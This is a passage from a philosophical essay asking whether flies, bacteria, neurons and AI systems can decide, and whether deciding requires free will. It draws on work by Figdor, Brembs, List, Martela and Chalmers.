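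The neurons that Groschner and colleagues studied raise a similar problem. Neurons ordinarily build up voltage until they fire, and Groschner and colleagues say that these cells have adapted that generic process to the task. If accumulating input up to a threshold were enough for deciding, a single neuron might decide, and so might many others that play no part in choosing between smells. A Literalist could accept that, but someone who can't has to explain why the fly's overall response is a decision when the firing of one of its cells isn't.

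Drayson also doubts that the model provides evidence of deciding, even in humans. Psychologists already assumed that the students were making decisions and used the model to learn how, just as physicists already knew that liquids were fluid before they used fluid dynamics to study them. Figdor therefore has to explain how the model can show that flies decide when it was never needed to show that people do. One possible answer is that a model built on known cases can help classify doubtful ones. A doctor may learn what a disease does to the blood from patients known to have it, then use a blood test on a patient who may not. But the doctor also needs to know how often healthy people test positive. Similarly, Figdor would need to know how often the drift-diffusion model fits things that don't decide.

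According to Drayson, Figdor allows that the model might fit something inanimate, such as a body of water. Figdor thinks this would be relevant evidence that the water makes decisions, but that we would have legitimate scientific reasons to reject that conclusion. Drayson thinks we have such reasons for the fly too, because psychologists' models of goals and remembered options don't fit it. Neither do neural models, such as those of activity in the lateral intraparietal cortex, a part of the primate brain.

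Figdor complains that these richer models set a human standard. Drayson answers that Ratcliff's model began with humans too, and that its drift is just an abstract summary of the evidence-gathering the richer models describe. The models of goals and options aren't tied to brains, since a computer could in principle carry out the same steps. So it isn't clear why Ratcliff's simpler model should be free of human bias when the others aren't. If it is less biased only because it leaves more out, it also leaves out whether the process has any physical effects, which Figdor presumably wants to keep.

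The two kinds of counterevidence don't seem equally strong. Flies have no intraparietal cortex, but Groschner and colleagues found a neural mechanism for accumulating evidence in them. In these fly neurons, the evidence accumulates as voltage that builds up before the cell fires, whereas in primates neuroscientists have mostly looked for it in changing firing rates. Drayson accepts that different physical systems can have the same psychological properties, so this difference shouldn't count for much on her view. The absence of goals and remembered options would matter more, though even that depends on how much deciding requires. The student watching the dots doesn't retrieve options from memory either, because the experimenter has told her what they are, yet it seems natural to say that she decides.

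According to Drayson, Figdor also sometimes seems to use the model to determine what "decide" refers to, so that anything that fits the model decides. The objection about traffic would then be irrelevant, and it would follow that flies decide, but only by a stipulation that a critic could reject. The stipulation would also remove the legitimate reasons for denying that the body of water decides.

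Drayson uses the philosopher Ned Block's names for the two possible errors here. Chauvinism is denying a psychological property to something that has it, and liberalism is ascribing one to something that doesn't. She thinks Figdor guards only against chauvinism. In *Why literalism is still the best game in town* (2020), her response to Drayson and two other commentators, Figdor concluded that the exchange had strengthened Literalism.

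### Did the experimenters already assume that flies decide?

García Rodríguez argues that Figdor can't use the fly experiment to show that flies decide, because the researchers assumed from the start that they do. Figdor admits this in a passage he quotes from her book: "The study did not aim to show that fruit flies make decisions." The researchers used the model to investigate whether the FoxP mutation affected the speed and accuracy of the flies' decisions.

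García Rodríguez compares Figdor's argument with the traditional one for other minds, using the story of a man who lives among people and automata that look and act just like them. All the other people die without his noticing. When he later wonders whether his neighbours have minds, he reasons that they probably do, because this is the simplest explanation of why they behave as he does. He is wrong, because only automata are left. Simplicity may be a reasonable guide to what someone is thinking if we already know that they think. But García Rodríguez holds that it can't settle whether they think once someone has raised the possibility that they don't. Similarly, Figdor can use the model to work out how flies gather evidence if they are deciders, but not to show that they are.

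She could turn to other evidence, such as the flexible and complex behaviour of flies. García Rodríguez thinks this evidence has the same weakness. A critic who doubts that flies have cognitive capacities can accept that their behaviour is flexible and still deny that it has the same kind of explanation as our behaviour.

Figdor replied in *Beyond the human standard in the cognitive domain* (2020). García Rodríguez reports in his response that she said the comparison with other minds played only a supporting role and her main argument was from scientific practice. On this argument, scientists regularly extend models to new cases, and nobody can fault them for assuming that flies are doing something cognitive, because that assumption is part of extending a model of cognition to flies.

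García Rodríguez answers that the scientists were free to assume that psychological verbs literally apply to flies, because that wasn't the question they were asking. Figdor is asking that question, so she can't rely on their assumption to answer it. If she argues that flies decide because scientists treat them as deciding, she repeats her premise. If she argues that it would be simpler for people and flies to share a capacity, she again faces the problem raised by the man among the automata. García Rodríguez claims to have shown only that this argument doesn't establish Literalism, not that Literalism is false.

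He is right about an argument that relies only on the researchers' choice of words, because they could have called their measurements "latency before turning" and recorded the same numbers. His charge is less convincing against the argument from simplicity. Someone unsure whether flies decide can check that the model fits without assuming an answer, and may reasonably take similar behaviour as some evidence of a similar cause. The man among the automata also had some evidence. His conclusion was false, but any argument that offers probability rather than proof can lead to a false conclusion.

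The argument from simplicity may therefore be weak without being circular. It is certainly weaker for flies than for other people. My neighbour has a brain like mine and can tell me how she made up her mind, and neither is true of a fly. Each known difference makes it less surprising if similar response times have different causes. But someone who reasons this way is weighing evidence about flies, as Drayson does, and no longer needs to accuse Figdor of begging the question.

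### A definition that starts from many organisms

Both sides began with human decisions and asked whether flies are similar enough. In *Model Organisms for Studying Decision-Making* (2021), Linus Huang, Leonardo Bich and William Bechtel instead look for what the control mechanisms of very different organisms have in common, and use this to build a minimal conception of deciding. Their examples include the bacterium *E. coli*, jellyfish, the roundworm *C. elegans* and lampreys.

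A control mechanism responds to conditions in or around an organism by changing what the organism's other mechanisms do. *E. coli*, for example, swims in straight runs and occasionally tumbles, which points it in a new direction. When its receptors register a rising concentration of a nutrient, it tumbles less often and so tends to keep going the same way. The motors move the bacterium, and the receptors affect when the motors change what they are doing. On this sort of view, deciding roughly means that such mechanisms select one activity over another in response to what they register.

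Flies in the Oxford chamber seem to meet the definition easily, because their neurons register the smell and the result affects which way they walk. The definition also points to features that the drift-diffusion model leaves out. Huang, Bich and Bechtel argue that organisms typically have many control mechanisms, spread through the body rather than arranged in a simple chain of command. They also stress that chemical signals adjust how these mechanisms work. Biologists can look for such features in a worm or a person without first asking how similar the two are.

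A critic could object that if we learn what deciding is partly from the example of *E. coli*, we have already assumed that bacteria decide. Figdor finds the reverse mistake in people who collect only human examples. Huang, Bich and Bechtel can avoid this objection by offering their definition as a proposal about what biologists should study, and judging it by what it helps biologists explain. But a critic could then accept everything they discover about bacteria and still use "decide" in a stricter sense.

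The definition may also be too broad. A thermostat registers the temperature and switches a boiler on or off, but few people would say that it decides to heat the house. The definition could exclude thermostats by requiring that the mechanism help keep a living thing alive, as the receptors of *E. coli* do by steering it towards food. That would still include every bacterium, and it would exclude a chess program however well it searched. The definition still wouldn't mention free will, so someone who thinks free will separates real deciding from bacterial control would have to say what free will adds and how we could tell whether a fly has it.

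## Could animals, cells or machines have free will?

The free will objection assumes both that deciding requires free will and that flies, neurons or programs don't have it. People who make the objection often think the second assumption is too obvious to need evidence. But some biologists argue from experiments that flies have a little free will, and some philosophers now say the same of computer programs. If they are right, the objection fails for those systems even if nothing can decide without free will.

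### A fly with nothing to react to

If a fly turns only when something makes it turn, it should stop turning when there is nothing to react to. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* by gluing fruit flies to hooks and suspending each one inside a drum lit evenly from behind. The fly could beat its wings and try to turn but couldn't go anywhere, and a meter measured the twisting force of each attempt. For half an hour, thirteen flies saw only white, and nothing they did changed what they saw. Two comparison groups of thirteen flies each could rotate the drum by trying to turn. One group saw a single black stripe and the other an even pattern.

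Flies in free flight travel fairly straight between sudden, sharp turns. The flies in the white drum kept attempting such turns, both left and right, although their surroundings stayed the same. Their turns were therefore not fixed responses to anything around them.

The turns might still have been due to noise in the fly's nervous system. To find out, Maye and colleagues compared the intervals between turns with three increasingly complicated kinds of noise:

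1. **Turns at a constant average rate.** A Geiger counter near a lump of granite clicks in this way. If turns came every two seconds on average, fewer than one interval in a hundred would last more than ten seconds. The flies produced too many long intervals to fit this pattern.
2. **Turns at a rate that itself varies at random.** This can produce a realistic mixture of short and long intervals, but their order carries no information. Shuffling the flies' intervals destroyed some of the structure in them, whereas shuffling the simulated ones made no significant difference.
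3. **A chain of random processes, each setting the rate of the next.** With suitable settings, such a chain can link intervals that are far apart. But the links were weaker than those in the flies that saw only white.

The researchers also used part of each record to predict the rest. Their predictions improved when they allowed for nonlinear effects, in which a small change can have a disproportionately large result. They concluded that the turns come mainly from a nonlinear process in the fly's brain, which they call an initiator, with some noise added.

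They also argued that this process must be unstable. Their evidence was a computer model with one part that triggered turns and two others that produced left and right turns. Its output looked nonlinear only when they set it to be unstable. This is the weakest part of the argument, because at those settings the model no longer behaved like a fly.

### Unpredictable turns

An unstable process can be unpredictable even if it is deterministic. For example, take a number x between 0 and 1 and keep replacing it using this rule:

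next x = 4 × x × (1 − x)

A starting value of 0.2 gives about 0.0002 after 13 steps, while 0.2001 gives about 0.74. Someone who could measure the starting value only to three decimal places couldn't predict the result, even though the starting value and the rule completely determine it.

Maye and colleagues accept that this may be true of flies. They call the initiator "largely deterministic" but say it refutes determinism about behaviour, meaning the idea that one could predict exactly what an animal will do. Determinism in the philosophers' sense could still be true, so the experiment doesn't show whether a fly that turned left could have turned right given the same past and laws of nature.

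*Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* makes a similar point about robots. The robots in its experiments had deterministic controllers, but their behaviour still varied in ways that an observer couldn't trace to an exact source. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), researchers ran programs built on language models 18 times without giving them a task. The programs fell into patterns that depended on which model they used, rather than exploring at random, and the researchers attributed these patterns to the human writing in the models' training data. Ordered behaviour in the absence of a task or stimulus is therefore not enough to establish free will.

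Spontaneous turns may also be less important when a fly has something to look at. Censi, Straw and colleagues (2013), in *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila*, found that a single feature of what a fly saw in free flight could explain 93 per cent of its turning decisions. The white drum experiment shows that flies can start turns by themselves, but not how often they do so elsewhere.

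### Free will as a matter of degree

Björn Brembs, one of the researchers who studied the tethered flies, proposed a biological theory of free will in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (2010). He rejects the idea that free will requires a soul. He thinks animals have free will to different degrees, so biologists should ask how much a fly has instead of whether it has any.

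Brembs argues that evolution favours some unpredictability because other animals exploit predictable behaviour. When a fish senses a sudden change of pressure on one side, it darts the other way. The tentacled snake triggers this reflex with a part of its body further back, so the fish darts into its mouth. Cockroaches are harder to catch because they run away from a puff of air at an angle that a predator can't predict.

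Brembs suggests that the brain may produce free actions in two stages. The first generates possible actions, partly by chance, and the second selects one based on the animal's reasons and desires. He compares this to evolution, in which mutations arise by chance but natural selection keeps only some of them. He doesn't think the animal has to be conscious of either stage.

One of Brembs's examples is a leech's nervous system removed from the body. The same electrical stimulus sometimes makes it produce the signals for swimming and sometimes those for crawling. Brembs connects such results with the idea that an agent could have done otherwise. But the nervous system may have been in a slightly different state each time, which could explain the results. Brembs says there isn't enough data to estimate how much quantum chance contributes to what brains do, yet he claims that brains can make a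 different choice given identical circumstances and history. No experiment with repeated stimuli can establish this, because the second trial always has a different history from the first.

Brembs has better evidence that flies control their behaviour. In other experiments, researchers pointed a heat beam at a tethered fly whenever it tried to turn left. The fly had been turning left and right about equally, but it learned to make fewer left turns. Its behaviour therefore depended on its consequences, which is part of what compatibilists look for in control by reasons. People can do much more than this, but anyone who says that flies have no such control needs to explain how the fly learned to turn left less often.

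Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist who also thinks that free will evolved, is more cautious about the simplest organisms. In his book *Free Agents* (2023), he credits bacteria with acting for reasons but not with deciding. A bacterium swims towards food because food keeps it alive, whereas a stone has no such reason to roll downhill. But it doesn't follow that the bacterium weighed one direction against another. People also act for reasons without deciding, as Mele did when he unlocked his office door without being in doubt. If Mitchell is right, evidence that a system acts for reasons isn't enough to show that it decides.

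### List's three conditions

In his 1979 essay *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy recommended ascribing mental qualities to machines one at a time. A thermostat, for example, might have beliefs about whether the room is too hot, too cold or all right, but no beliefs about anything else. He thought it legitimate to ascribe a quality to a machine when doing so gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. On this approach, we can say that a machine has a goal without also saying that it has free will.

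The philosopher Christian List has since developed a test for free will itself. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency.** It acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** It has more than one course of action to choose from.
- **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. For example, a committee member's intention to vote yes makes the difference if she wouldn't have raised her arm without it, and would also have raised her arm in similar circumstances if she had the same intention.

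A person who signs a contract in normal circumstances meets these conditions, but a sleepwalker doesn't. To find out whether another system meets them, List asks whether we can explain its behaviour better by assuming that it does. He treats the explanation's success as evidence of free will, not as what it means to have it. Dietrich and List argued for the existence of preferences in the same way.

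List thinks the second condition is compatible with determinism, although the two seem to conflict. Suppose a diner is hesitating between soup and salad, and her brain could be in any of four precise states. Two of them can lead only to soup, and the other two only to salad. But "she is hesitating" is true of all four, so given only that description, she might order either. List argues that we explain human actions with descriptions like this one, so the alternatives that matter for free will are the ones such descriptions leave open.

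In Why Evolution Is True's *Once more* (2019), a biologist calls List's view "frankly dualist" and complains that List doesn't explain convincingly how free will arises. The charge of dualism seems unfair, since List holds that physical states of the brain realise every mental state. But his view of possibility also applies to things that aren't agents. The description "the coin is spinning" leaves two outcomes open, even if the coin's exact motion allows only one. List agrees that a system can be deterministic in its details and indeterministic at a coarser level whether or not it is an agent. His second condition therefore excludes very little by itself, and the requirement of intentional agency does most of the excluding.

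List concludes that an AI system could have free will, but doesn't claim that any existing system does. He excludes chess computers and thermostats because we can explain them at least as simply without treating them as agents. The chess computer is a less clear case than this suggests. We can describe it as following a fixed rule from each position to the next, but the obvious way to state the rule is that it plays the move with the highest score. List admits in a footnote that one might argue such a description hasn't really eliminated the program's goal.

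The resonator neuron fails more clearly, because we can explain when it fires with an equation for its voltage, and ascribing a goal to it adds nothing. Flies are harder to classify. Maye and colleagues explained the flies' turns in the white drum without ascribing goals, but it is natural to mention a goal when a fly learns to avoid heat.

List also separates free will from consciousness and moral responsibility. He thinks great apes plausibly have free will, although they largely lack the moral understanding that responsibility requires. If he is right, we can't infer that an animal lacks free will just because it doesn't deserve blame.

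### Martela's claim about language models

The Finnish philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela goes further than List. In a 2025 article in *AI and Ethics*, he argues that agents built on large language models already have what he calls functional free will. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes his two cases: Voyager, a program that plays Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building things; and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft.

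An agent like Voyager uses a language model to break a large goal into smaller tasks, check its progress and change its plans. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes how Voyager also builds a library of skills through its own experiments. Suppose it makes a stone pickaxe before looking for iron. We can explain this by saying that it wants iron and represents the pickaxe as a way to get it, which is more informative than listing the language model's calculations.

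In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, Martela says that something has free will if we must assume it makes free choices to understand its behaviour from the outside. He believes both of his cases pass this test.

Engineers can read Voyager's instructions and inspect its plans, so they don't have to judge it only from the outside. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that we should consider how a system works, as well as what it does, when judging whether it is an agent. Martela could answer that we still need to mention Voyager's goals after reading its code, just as we still mention a person's goals after studying her brain. That may be true, but the engineers' explanation would have to fail in some way before we could say that we *must* assume free choices. Spitenik is an imaginary drone, so it can illustrate the three conditions but can't show that any real machine meets them.

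List discusses a related objection from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks we should regard such machines as collaborating with the people who start and supervise them, not as acting on their own. List replies that a system may have agency only while working on a task, just as a hibernating animal's agency is temporarily dormant. List also worries that Martela's distinction between functional and physical free will makes the functional kind sound inferior. In List's view, free will belongs only to agents, so there is no physical kind to compare it with.

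*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) makes the most direct case against free will in language models. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and Keshet argues that this randomness varies the output but doesn't make the model its author. He is right, but List and Martela don't base their arguments on randomness.

Keshet's other argument concerns meaning and commitment. A broken thermometer that reads 22°C in a cold room hasn't made a mistake, because the number means something only to the people who read it. Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's words. A model may produce an argument in one conversation that people should keep their promises, and in another that they may break them, without regarding either conclusion as binding. He applies this even to models that work through several candidate answers and choose the most frequent one, because that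 choice doesn't require recognising any of the answers as supported by reasons.

If Keshet is right, language models lack the free will that moral responsibility requires, but they may still be able to decide. The two-year-old who hesitated between the cups probably didn't regard her choice as a commitment she would have to defend, yet she seems to have made up her mind. To show that language models can't decide, Keshet would have to rely on his claim that their states mean nothing to them, which is disputed. List points out that researchers have found parts of language models that track places and dates, which may be early signs of an internal picture of the world. Critics can reply that a map also represents places, though its markings mean nothing to the map.

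Martela says his conclusion makes it easier to blame AI. He compares this to blaming a dog that attacks a child, so that the dog learns not to attack again, while the owner remains responsible. The father in the biscuit example blamed his three-year-old in the same way. This kind of blame may be useful even if neither the dog nor the AI deserves to suffer.

### Defining free will by choosing

If we accept List's conditions for free will, it would be circular to argue that a chess program doesn't choose its moves because it has no free will. According to List, when we explain something as an intentional agent, we assume that it has options, evaluates them and chooses one. He denies that the program has free will because we don't need to treat it as making choices.

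Other accounts have the same problem. Martela asks whether we must assume that a system makes free choices. In the model that Brembs favours, the second stage "decides which of those actions will be initiated", so we need to know whether a fly decides before we can say it has free will of this kind. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) defines free will as an agent's ability to make "its own selection" from alternatives that it has put together itself. Keshet reasons in much the same way when he denies that language models have free will, partly because they don't deliberate or commit themselves to an outcome.

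We can't use any of these verdicts to find out whether something chooses. We can't establish that it has free will without establishing that it chooses, and if it lacks free will, it may still choose. Similarly, every grandmother has had a child, but a woman who isn't a grandmother may still have children.

This doesn't mean the definitions are wrong, since List and Brembs want to know which systems have free will, not which ones choose. List's definition may even make it true that choosing requires free will. If everything that chooses is an intentional agent with alternatives and control over its actions, then everything that chooses has free will in his sense. But this doesn't help the objector much. To deny that a fly has free will, the objector would have to show that it fails one of these three conditions, and that evidence would count against its choosing without any mention of free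 will.

We can investigate whether a system can prefer or decide without first settling whether it has free will. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes programs that control characters in a simulated town called Smallville and choose how to behave by observing, reflecting and planning. An engineer could remove the planning step and see whether the characters still coordinated their actions over a day. The result would be evidence about how the programs select actions.

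### Free particles

An objector could avoid the circle with a definition of free will that doesn't mention choosing. The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen used one in quantum physics. As *On the Free Will Theorem* (2022) states it, a particle's response to an experiment is free if events in its past light cone don't determine it. The past light cone contains every event whose influence could have reached the response without travelling faster than light.

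Conway and Kochen, in *The Free Will Theorem*, argue that if experimenters have free will in this sense, so do particles. In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. For one type of particle, physicists can measure a quantity called the squared spin in three perpendicular directions. Quantum theory predicts that they will always get two 1s and one 0, in some order.
2. Suppose that the past had already fixed the result for every direction. We could then write a list assigning 1 or 0 to each one. But there is a set of 33 directions for which no such list gives every perpendicular trio two 1s and one 0.
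3. The result for one direction might instead depend on which other directions the experimenter measures with it. To exclude this, Conway and Kochen consider two distant particles that always give matching results for the same direction. Nothing travelling at the speed of light or slower could tell either particle what the other experimenter had chosen to measure.
4. So if the past didn't fix the experimenters' choices, it didn't fix the particles' responses either.

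In *The Strong Free Will Theorem*, Conway and Kochen (2008) wrote that if humans have free will, particles have "their own small share of this valuable commodity". Yet nobody concludes that a particle prefers 1 to 0, or decides which result to give. *Quantum Mechanics* (2010) objects that this definition of free will requires only that something be absent. It argues that the experimenters' freedom is appealing because they can actually make choices, and that it is unreasonable to attribute an active choice to the particles.

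The free will condition makes free will necessary for deciding, not sufficient, so free particles that decide nothing don't refute it. But their kind of freedom contributes little to preferring or deciding. If the theorem applies to particles everywhere, it applies to those inside a resonator neuron. Even if their freedom affected when the cell fired, the cell would be no closer to preferring one rhythm to another.

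The definition also makes the objector's second premise harder to defend. To say that a fly lacks free will in this sense, the objector would have to show that the fly's past determines everything it does. Brembs thinks that brains can amplify very small disturbances, some of which may come from quantum chance, so nobody can assume that the fly's behaviour is determined.

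## How can the dispute be settled without assuming the answer?

Nobody knows whether everything a fly does follows from its past and the laws of nature. If we had to find out before saying whether flies decide, we would have to wait just as long to say whether people do. Philosophers and psychologists have suggested ways to make progress sooner. A fair method is one that both sides could accept before knowing the result, so it can't assume that deciding requires free will or that flies decide.

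A bacterium is a good test case because it is much simpler than a fly. *E. coli* swims towards sugar by tumbling, or changing direction, less often when the sugar concentration around it is rising. Suppose a biologist writes that the bacterium decides to keep swimming. How could we find out whether that is true?

### Where should the burden of proof lie?

Figdor's default is that we should take biologists' psychological verbs literally, and assume that they refer to the same capacities as in humans, unless someone gives a good reason not to. This puts the burden of proof on the objector. Much like the presumption of innocence, the default is a rule about who has to produce evidence, and isn't itself evidence. Such a rule needs a justification, and the usual one in court is that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

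Figdor bases her justification on how verbs work. Tzeltal, a Mayan language, has different verbs for eating soft things, crunchy things and bread. The verb for eating soft things can't literally apply to eating a carrot, but English "eat" applies to almost any food. Figdor argues that common verbs usually carry little information about the things involved, so we can extend them to new cases without changing what they refer to. In her view, "prefer" and "decide" are more like "eat" than like the Tzeltal verbs.

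Figdor supports this with an experiment by Snedeker and Gleitman, who asked people to identify missing verbs. For "think" and "know", participants succeeded only about 10 per cent of the time when they had the scene, the sentence's nouns, or both. That rose to close to 90 per cent when they could also see the sentence's grammar, even with nonsense words replacing the real ones. Figdor points out that grammar may require an agent without requiring a human one. But working out which verb fits a sentence is different from knowing which creatures the verb is true of, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about bacteria.

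C. Lloyd Morgan, one of the founders of comparative psychology, warned against explaining an animal's action by a higher psychological process if a lower one could fairly explain it. Buckner notes in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* that many researchers take this to mean that we should assume lower processes by default, until someone shows that they aren't enough. Buckner adopts a weaker reading, on which we should stay agnostic when either kind of process could explain the results.

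Figdor's default is about what a sentence means, and Morgan's rule is about what to believe, so the two are compatible. A biologist could take "the bacterium decides" literally and, following Morgan, think it false. Figdor's default can therefore rebut the objection that the biologist must be speaking metaphorically, but it can't show that bacteria decide.

Whether Literalism should be the default also depends on the alternatives. García Rodríguez observes that Figdor treats Literalism as the default and argues that no rival is better. That strategy works only if she has considered every serious rival, and he thinks she missed one, the No-Core view. If Literalism is the default, objectors must argue that deciding requires free will, but its default status doesn't help us judge that argument.

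### Do people pass the same test?

We can also check whether an objector is asking more of the bacterium than of people. Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging animals by an exaggerated picture of what humans typically do. The word combines "anthropocentrism", which means treating humans as the standard, with "confabulation", which here means making up stories about our own abilities.

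Buckner's main example is the dispute over whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. Both sides agree that when chimpanzees compete, they have had some success in responding to what other chimpanzees can see, but that they have largely failed when they have to cooperate. Some researchers think success in competition is enough. Sceptics such as Daniel Povinelli require the animal to represent mental states and reason about them across very different situations. Yet Povinelli has conceded that people don't rely on this ability in most of their everyday dealings with one another.

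Buckner says that sceptics have made the vague phrase "theory of mind" precise by choosing the best human performance as the threshold. He compares this mistake to deciding how little hair makes someone bald just after thinking of Patrick Stewart. He leaves open whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, and argues that further experiments can't settle the matter until researchers agree on what the phrase should mean.

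Requiring free will can involve the same mistake. Nobody has shown that a person could have acted differently given the same past and laws of nature, since no experimenter can rerun a moment of someone's life. So an objector can't deny that the bacterium decides just because nobody has shown that it could have tumbled, unless they also deny that people decide. Most people also don't reflect on their reasons when they order lunch. If we still say that they decide what to eat, deciding can't require reflection, and the bacterium's lack of reflection doesn't rule out that it decides.

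Treating people and bacteria alike doesn't tell us what the standard should be. A determined sceptic can apply a very high standard to both and conclude that neither ever decides. An objector can also fairly use evidence about people that we don't have about bacteria, as long as they would count similar evidence from another creature. For example, a diner can explain why she chose the soup, and she might have chosen the salad if someone had told her that the soup contained peanuts.

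A fair comparison also requires comparable test conditions. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) describes a study in which people outperformed language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had received none. When another researcher, Lampinen, gave models a few worked examples, they did as well as the people or better. The first result was therefore weaker evidence about the models' abilities than it had seemed.

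Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a model's successful method just because humans use a different one. A system that learned a general way of adding numbers would be able to add, even if no human added that way. Buckner (2021) similarly suggests that people debating fair comparisons with AI should learn from comparative psychology. But Millière and Rathkopf warn that "fighting one bias by entrenching another won't foster impartiality". Even when critics are unfair to bacteria or machines, the claim that these things decide still needs evidence.

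### What happens if we take free will away?

We could start with a case that everyone accepts as a decision, remove free will from it, and see whether what made it a decision remains. Suppose a man is unsure which of two bicycles to buy. He rides both, compares their weights and prices, and buys the lighter one. Before removing free will, the two sides have to agree on what makes this a decision. They might say that he was unsure, that he compared the bicycles, and that the comparison ended his uncertainty.

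The result depends on what we mean by free will:

- **The control that blame requires.** Suppose the man has never been able to understand moral reasons, so he doesn't deserve blame for anything. He can still compare two bicycles and make up his mind.
- **Control by his own reasons.** Suppose that what he wants and believes has no effect on the conclusion he reaches, and he would have ended up favouring the lighter bicycle even if he had wanted a heavy one. It is then hard to see how he decided anything.
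- **The power to do otherwise given the same past and laws.** Suppose the past determined that he would compare the bicycles and prefer the lighter one. A compatibilist will say that everything on the agreed list is still there. Steward will say that the list left out the most important thing, which is that he settled the matter himself.

This method therefore gives a fairly clear answer about blame and reasons, but not about the open future. Steward wouldn't have agreed to the list, so the method can only show where she and the compatibilist differ. Adding "it was up to him in a way that determinism rules out" to the list without an argument would also be unfair, because it would build the free will condition into the description of the case.

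Removing one thing can stop another even when the first isn't part of the second. If the man's heart stopped, he wouldn't decide on a bicycle, but having a heart isn't part of deciding. Researchers who want to separate two capacities often look for cases of each without the other. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a student who passes a test by cheating and one who knows the material but fails because of nerves. Together, these cases show that knowledge and good marks can each occur without the other. To refute the free will condition, we need only one kind of case, a decision by something without free will. A person who has free will but isn't deciding anything, because she is asleep, is no evidence against the condition.

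The bacterium isn't a clear case, so we can't use the method to determine directly whether it decides. But we can use the method to get an idea of what to look for. If the man's decision depended on comparing options in light of what he wanted, we can ask whether anything like that happens in the bacterium.

### Must deciding have any necessary conditions?

So far, both sides have been looking for a feature that every decision must have. On García Rodríguez's No-Core view, there may be no such feature, because something needs only some features from an open-ended pool to belong to a psychological category.

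He illustrates this with eight features, most of them from Figdor's book:

- flexible and complex behaviour
- fitting the mathematical models that psychologists use
- complex internal relations to states such as beliefs and desires
- conscious feeling
- conceptual content
- following the norms of a community
- empathy, in the sense of taking another's point of view
- mental states that others can perceive directly, as we see joy in a smile

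Humans have all eight. He attributes the first to bacteria, tentatively suggests that they follow communal norms because they live in colonies, and denies that they have empathy or mental states that we can perceive directly. He marks the other four as undiscussed. On his view, bacteria can count as cognitive even though they are far from typical cases.

Free will isn't on his list, but the list is open-ended, so we could add it as a feature of typical deciders. This would explain why people who mostly think about typical cases find the free will condition plausible, and why biologists, who care more about flexible behaviour and mathematical models, don't notice anything missing.

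García Rodríguez reports that Figdor accepted much of this. He had interpreted her as believing that psychological capacities have essences, as gold has its atomic structure. She replied that she rejects essentialism and that the No-Core view is compatible with Literalism. But she wondered whether the No-Core view was really a version of the Technical view, on which "decide" refers to a weakened capacity when scientists apply it to non-humans. He answered that an atypical member of a category is still a full member, just as a cucumber is no less a fruit than an apple.

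The fruit example also reveals a weakness in García Rodríguez's argument. Fruits vary in sweetness, size and use, but every fruit comes from a plant, so a category can have many optional features and still have a requirement. The variety of things that decide therefore doesn't show that free will is optional. Without a separate reason to think that deciding has no requirements at all, he would be assuming that the free will condition is false.

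His reason is that psychological states are aspects of expressive behaviour, so we can often simply see that someone is happy or has made up her mind. Chemists, by contrast, had to look beneath the surface of gold to find what makes it gold. If nothing essential to a psychological state is hidden, scientists have no underlying component to discover. This view of the mind is controversial, and an objector could accept it and still say that what we see in such behaviour is a free agent.

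It may also be too easy for a process to count as cognitive. García Rodríguez writes that a process qualifies if it has "some feature or other" from the pool, so traffic would qualify if fitting a suitable mathematical model is enough to have one of those features. He could require several features or give some more weight. His list is also about cognition in general, so a biologist who wanted to know whether bacteria decide would need a list specific to deciding.

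### Are the two sides using one word for two things?

The biologist and the objector may agree about everything the bacterium does and disagree only about the word "decide". Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, takes an example from William James in which a man runs round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them. We can settle whether the man goes round the squirrel by separating two meanings of "going round". He does if it means being north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it.

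Chalmers proposes a test for such disputes:

1. Stop using the disputed word.
2. Try to state something that the two sides still disagree about, and that was part of their original disagreement.
3. If they can, the dispute was at least partly about the world. If they can't, it was probably only about the word.

He applies this to free will. A compatibilist and an incompatibilist who stop using the phrase "free will" may find that they still disagree about whether people can be morally responsible if determinism is true. Or they may agree that determinism leaves room for some responsibility, but not the kind that would justify punishing people because they deserve it. In that case, they were arguing only about how much responsibility the phrase implies. The same question can therefore be verbal for one pair of philosophers and not for another.

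Chalmers also suggests replacing a disputed word with numbered ones. Let decide₁ mean selecting one activity over another in response to what one senses, and let decide₂ mean doing this while having free will. The biologist and the objector may well agree that the bacterium decides₁ to keep swimming but doesn't decide₂ to. If so, their dispute over whether it decides is only about the word. They may still disagree about whether the bacterium represents the sugar ahead of it, or about whether only decisions₂ can justify blame. Those disagreements are real, and the two can discuss them without first agreeing on what "decide" means.

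Words can still matter sometimes. Chalmers mentions "murder", because whether an act counts as murder can have serious legal consequences. Suppose a law gave people the right to know who decided to refuse them a loan. If a program could decide, the bank might comply by naming its software. Legislators would then have to define "decide", and they would have good reason to choose a definition that required the bank to name somebody who could answer for the refusal. But biologists wouldn't have to use that definition when describing bacteria.

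Steward could also object that the test might leave her with no words for what she thinks a bacterium lacks. If we stopped her from using "decide", she would say that a bacterium doesn't settle what it does, but we could also rule out "settle", "act" and "up to it". Chalmers allows that a real disagreement can become impossible to state in this way. If a language's only moral word were "good", people who stopped using it couldn't state their moral disagreements, but they would still have them. He thinks that such cases are rare in English and arise only for especially basic concepts. Steward and her critics disagree partly about whether agency is one of those concepts, so the test can't show that their dispute is merely verbal.

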